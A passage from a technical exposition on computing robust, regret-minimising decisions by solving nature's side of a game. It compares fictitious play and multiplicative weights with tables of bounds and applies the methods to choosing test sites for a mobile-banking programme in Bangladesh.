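Solving nature's problem almost exactly gives only the right-hand end of the inequality, which is roughly how much a robust action could guarantee. It does not establish how much any particular action guarantees.

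The last row of the table shows that a nearly optimal prior can have a poor best response. The prior p = 0.501 limits the best payoff to 5.01, within 0.01 of the value of the game. Bet A is the only best response to this prior, so there is no tie to break, but it guarantees nothing. Moving p closer to 1/2 makes the prior as accurate as one likes without improving bet A's guarantee.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues found the same problem in the policy example when they ran the algorithm on nature's side. They gave nature a grid of 50,601 possible pairs of effects. After 17,378 rounds, they obtained a prior against which the smallest expected regret is 1.451, which is within the tolerance of 0.15. The best response to that prior is to introduce the policy whenever the estimate is positive. This rule has a worst-case regret of 1.744, which is 0.244 above the minimum and so fails the same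 tolerance.

The exact least favourable prior explains the failure. Under this prior, the effect in the experiment is always 0, and the effect in the target population is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The estimate therefore gives no information about the effect in the target population, so every rule is a best response, including very bad ones.

The run on nature's side still yields a good rule for the policy maker. In each round, the algorithm computes the policy maker's best response to nature's current prior. Randomising equally over all 17,378 responses gives a worst-case regret of 1.50004. Each response may be poor alone, but averaging them balances their weaknesses, as an even mixture of bet A and bet B does. Anyone who solves nature's problem this way therefore does better to keep the responses from every round than to compute one response to the final prior.

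### Speed, memory and the quality of the check

Fictitious play has weaker guarantees than multiplicative weights but was often faster in the tests by Aradillas Fernández and colleagues. In the next table, a planner chooses between treatments after a small trial. The planner minimises regret, so the bounds are reversed. The prior gives a lower bound on the smallest maximum regret that any rule can achieve, and the chosen rule's own maximum regret gives an upper bound.

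| Problem | Method | Rounds | Minutes | Lower bound from the prior | Largest regret of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two treatments | Fictitious play | 2,764 | 0.3 | 0.032726 | 0.032728 |
| Two treatments | Multiplicative weights | 2,764 | 1.6 | 0.023505 | 0.032737 |
| Three treatments | Fictitious play | 20 | 6.9 | 0.0441 | 0.1305 |
| Three treatments | Multiplicative weights | 20 | 28.0 | 0.0420 | 0.0845 |

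With two treatments, fictitious play and multiplicative weights found almost equally good rules, but fictitious play found a much better prior. This may be because the least favourable prior puts weight on only a few grid points. Fictitious play adds points one at a time, while multiplicative weights starts with all of them and has to shrink the weights on those that aren't needed.

With three treatments, the grid has about a billion points, and storing a weight for each took nearly 17 gigabytes of memory. A version that stores the past decision rules and recomputes the weights as needed gave the same answers with 0.7 gigabytes.

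After 20 rounds of multiplicative weights on the three-treatment problem, the bounds still differ by 0.042, half of the rule's regret. But the rule and the prior used in the check can come from different runs. On a coarser grid, 2,770 rounds of fictitious play gave a prior with a lower bound of 0.0834. Checked against that prior, the rule found in 20 rounds has regret within about 0.001 of the lowest possible.

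The check is only as reliable as the two best responses it uses. If a program misses the true worst case, it overstates the payoff that the action guarantees, and the computed difference is too small. Using a grid of nature's choices or a search that stops at a local minimum can cause this error. Leaving out some of the decision maker's actions can likewise make the computed best payoff against the prior too low.

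Aradillas Fernández and colleagues met this difficulty when they studied where to test a mobile-banking training programme in Bangladesh. They had three candidate sites and wanted the results to guide decisions at 38 others. The algorithm took about five minutes and returned a lottery that gives the most representative site a probability of about 0.6. Nature's problem is to choose the programme's effects at all 41 sites, and the shape of its objective does not let a standard solver confirm that it has found the worst case. The guarantee therefore holds only if the solver found it. If the solver misses the worst case by at most δ in each round, the error bound rises from ε to ε + δ, but they have no bound on δ in this application.
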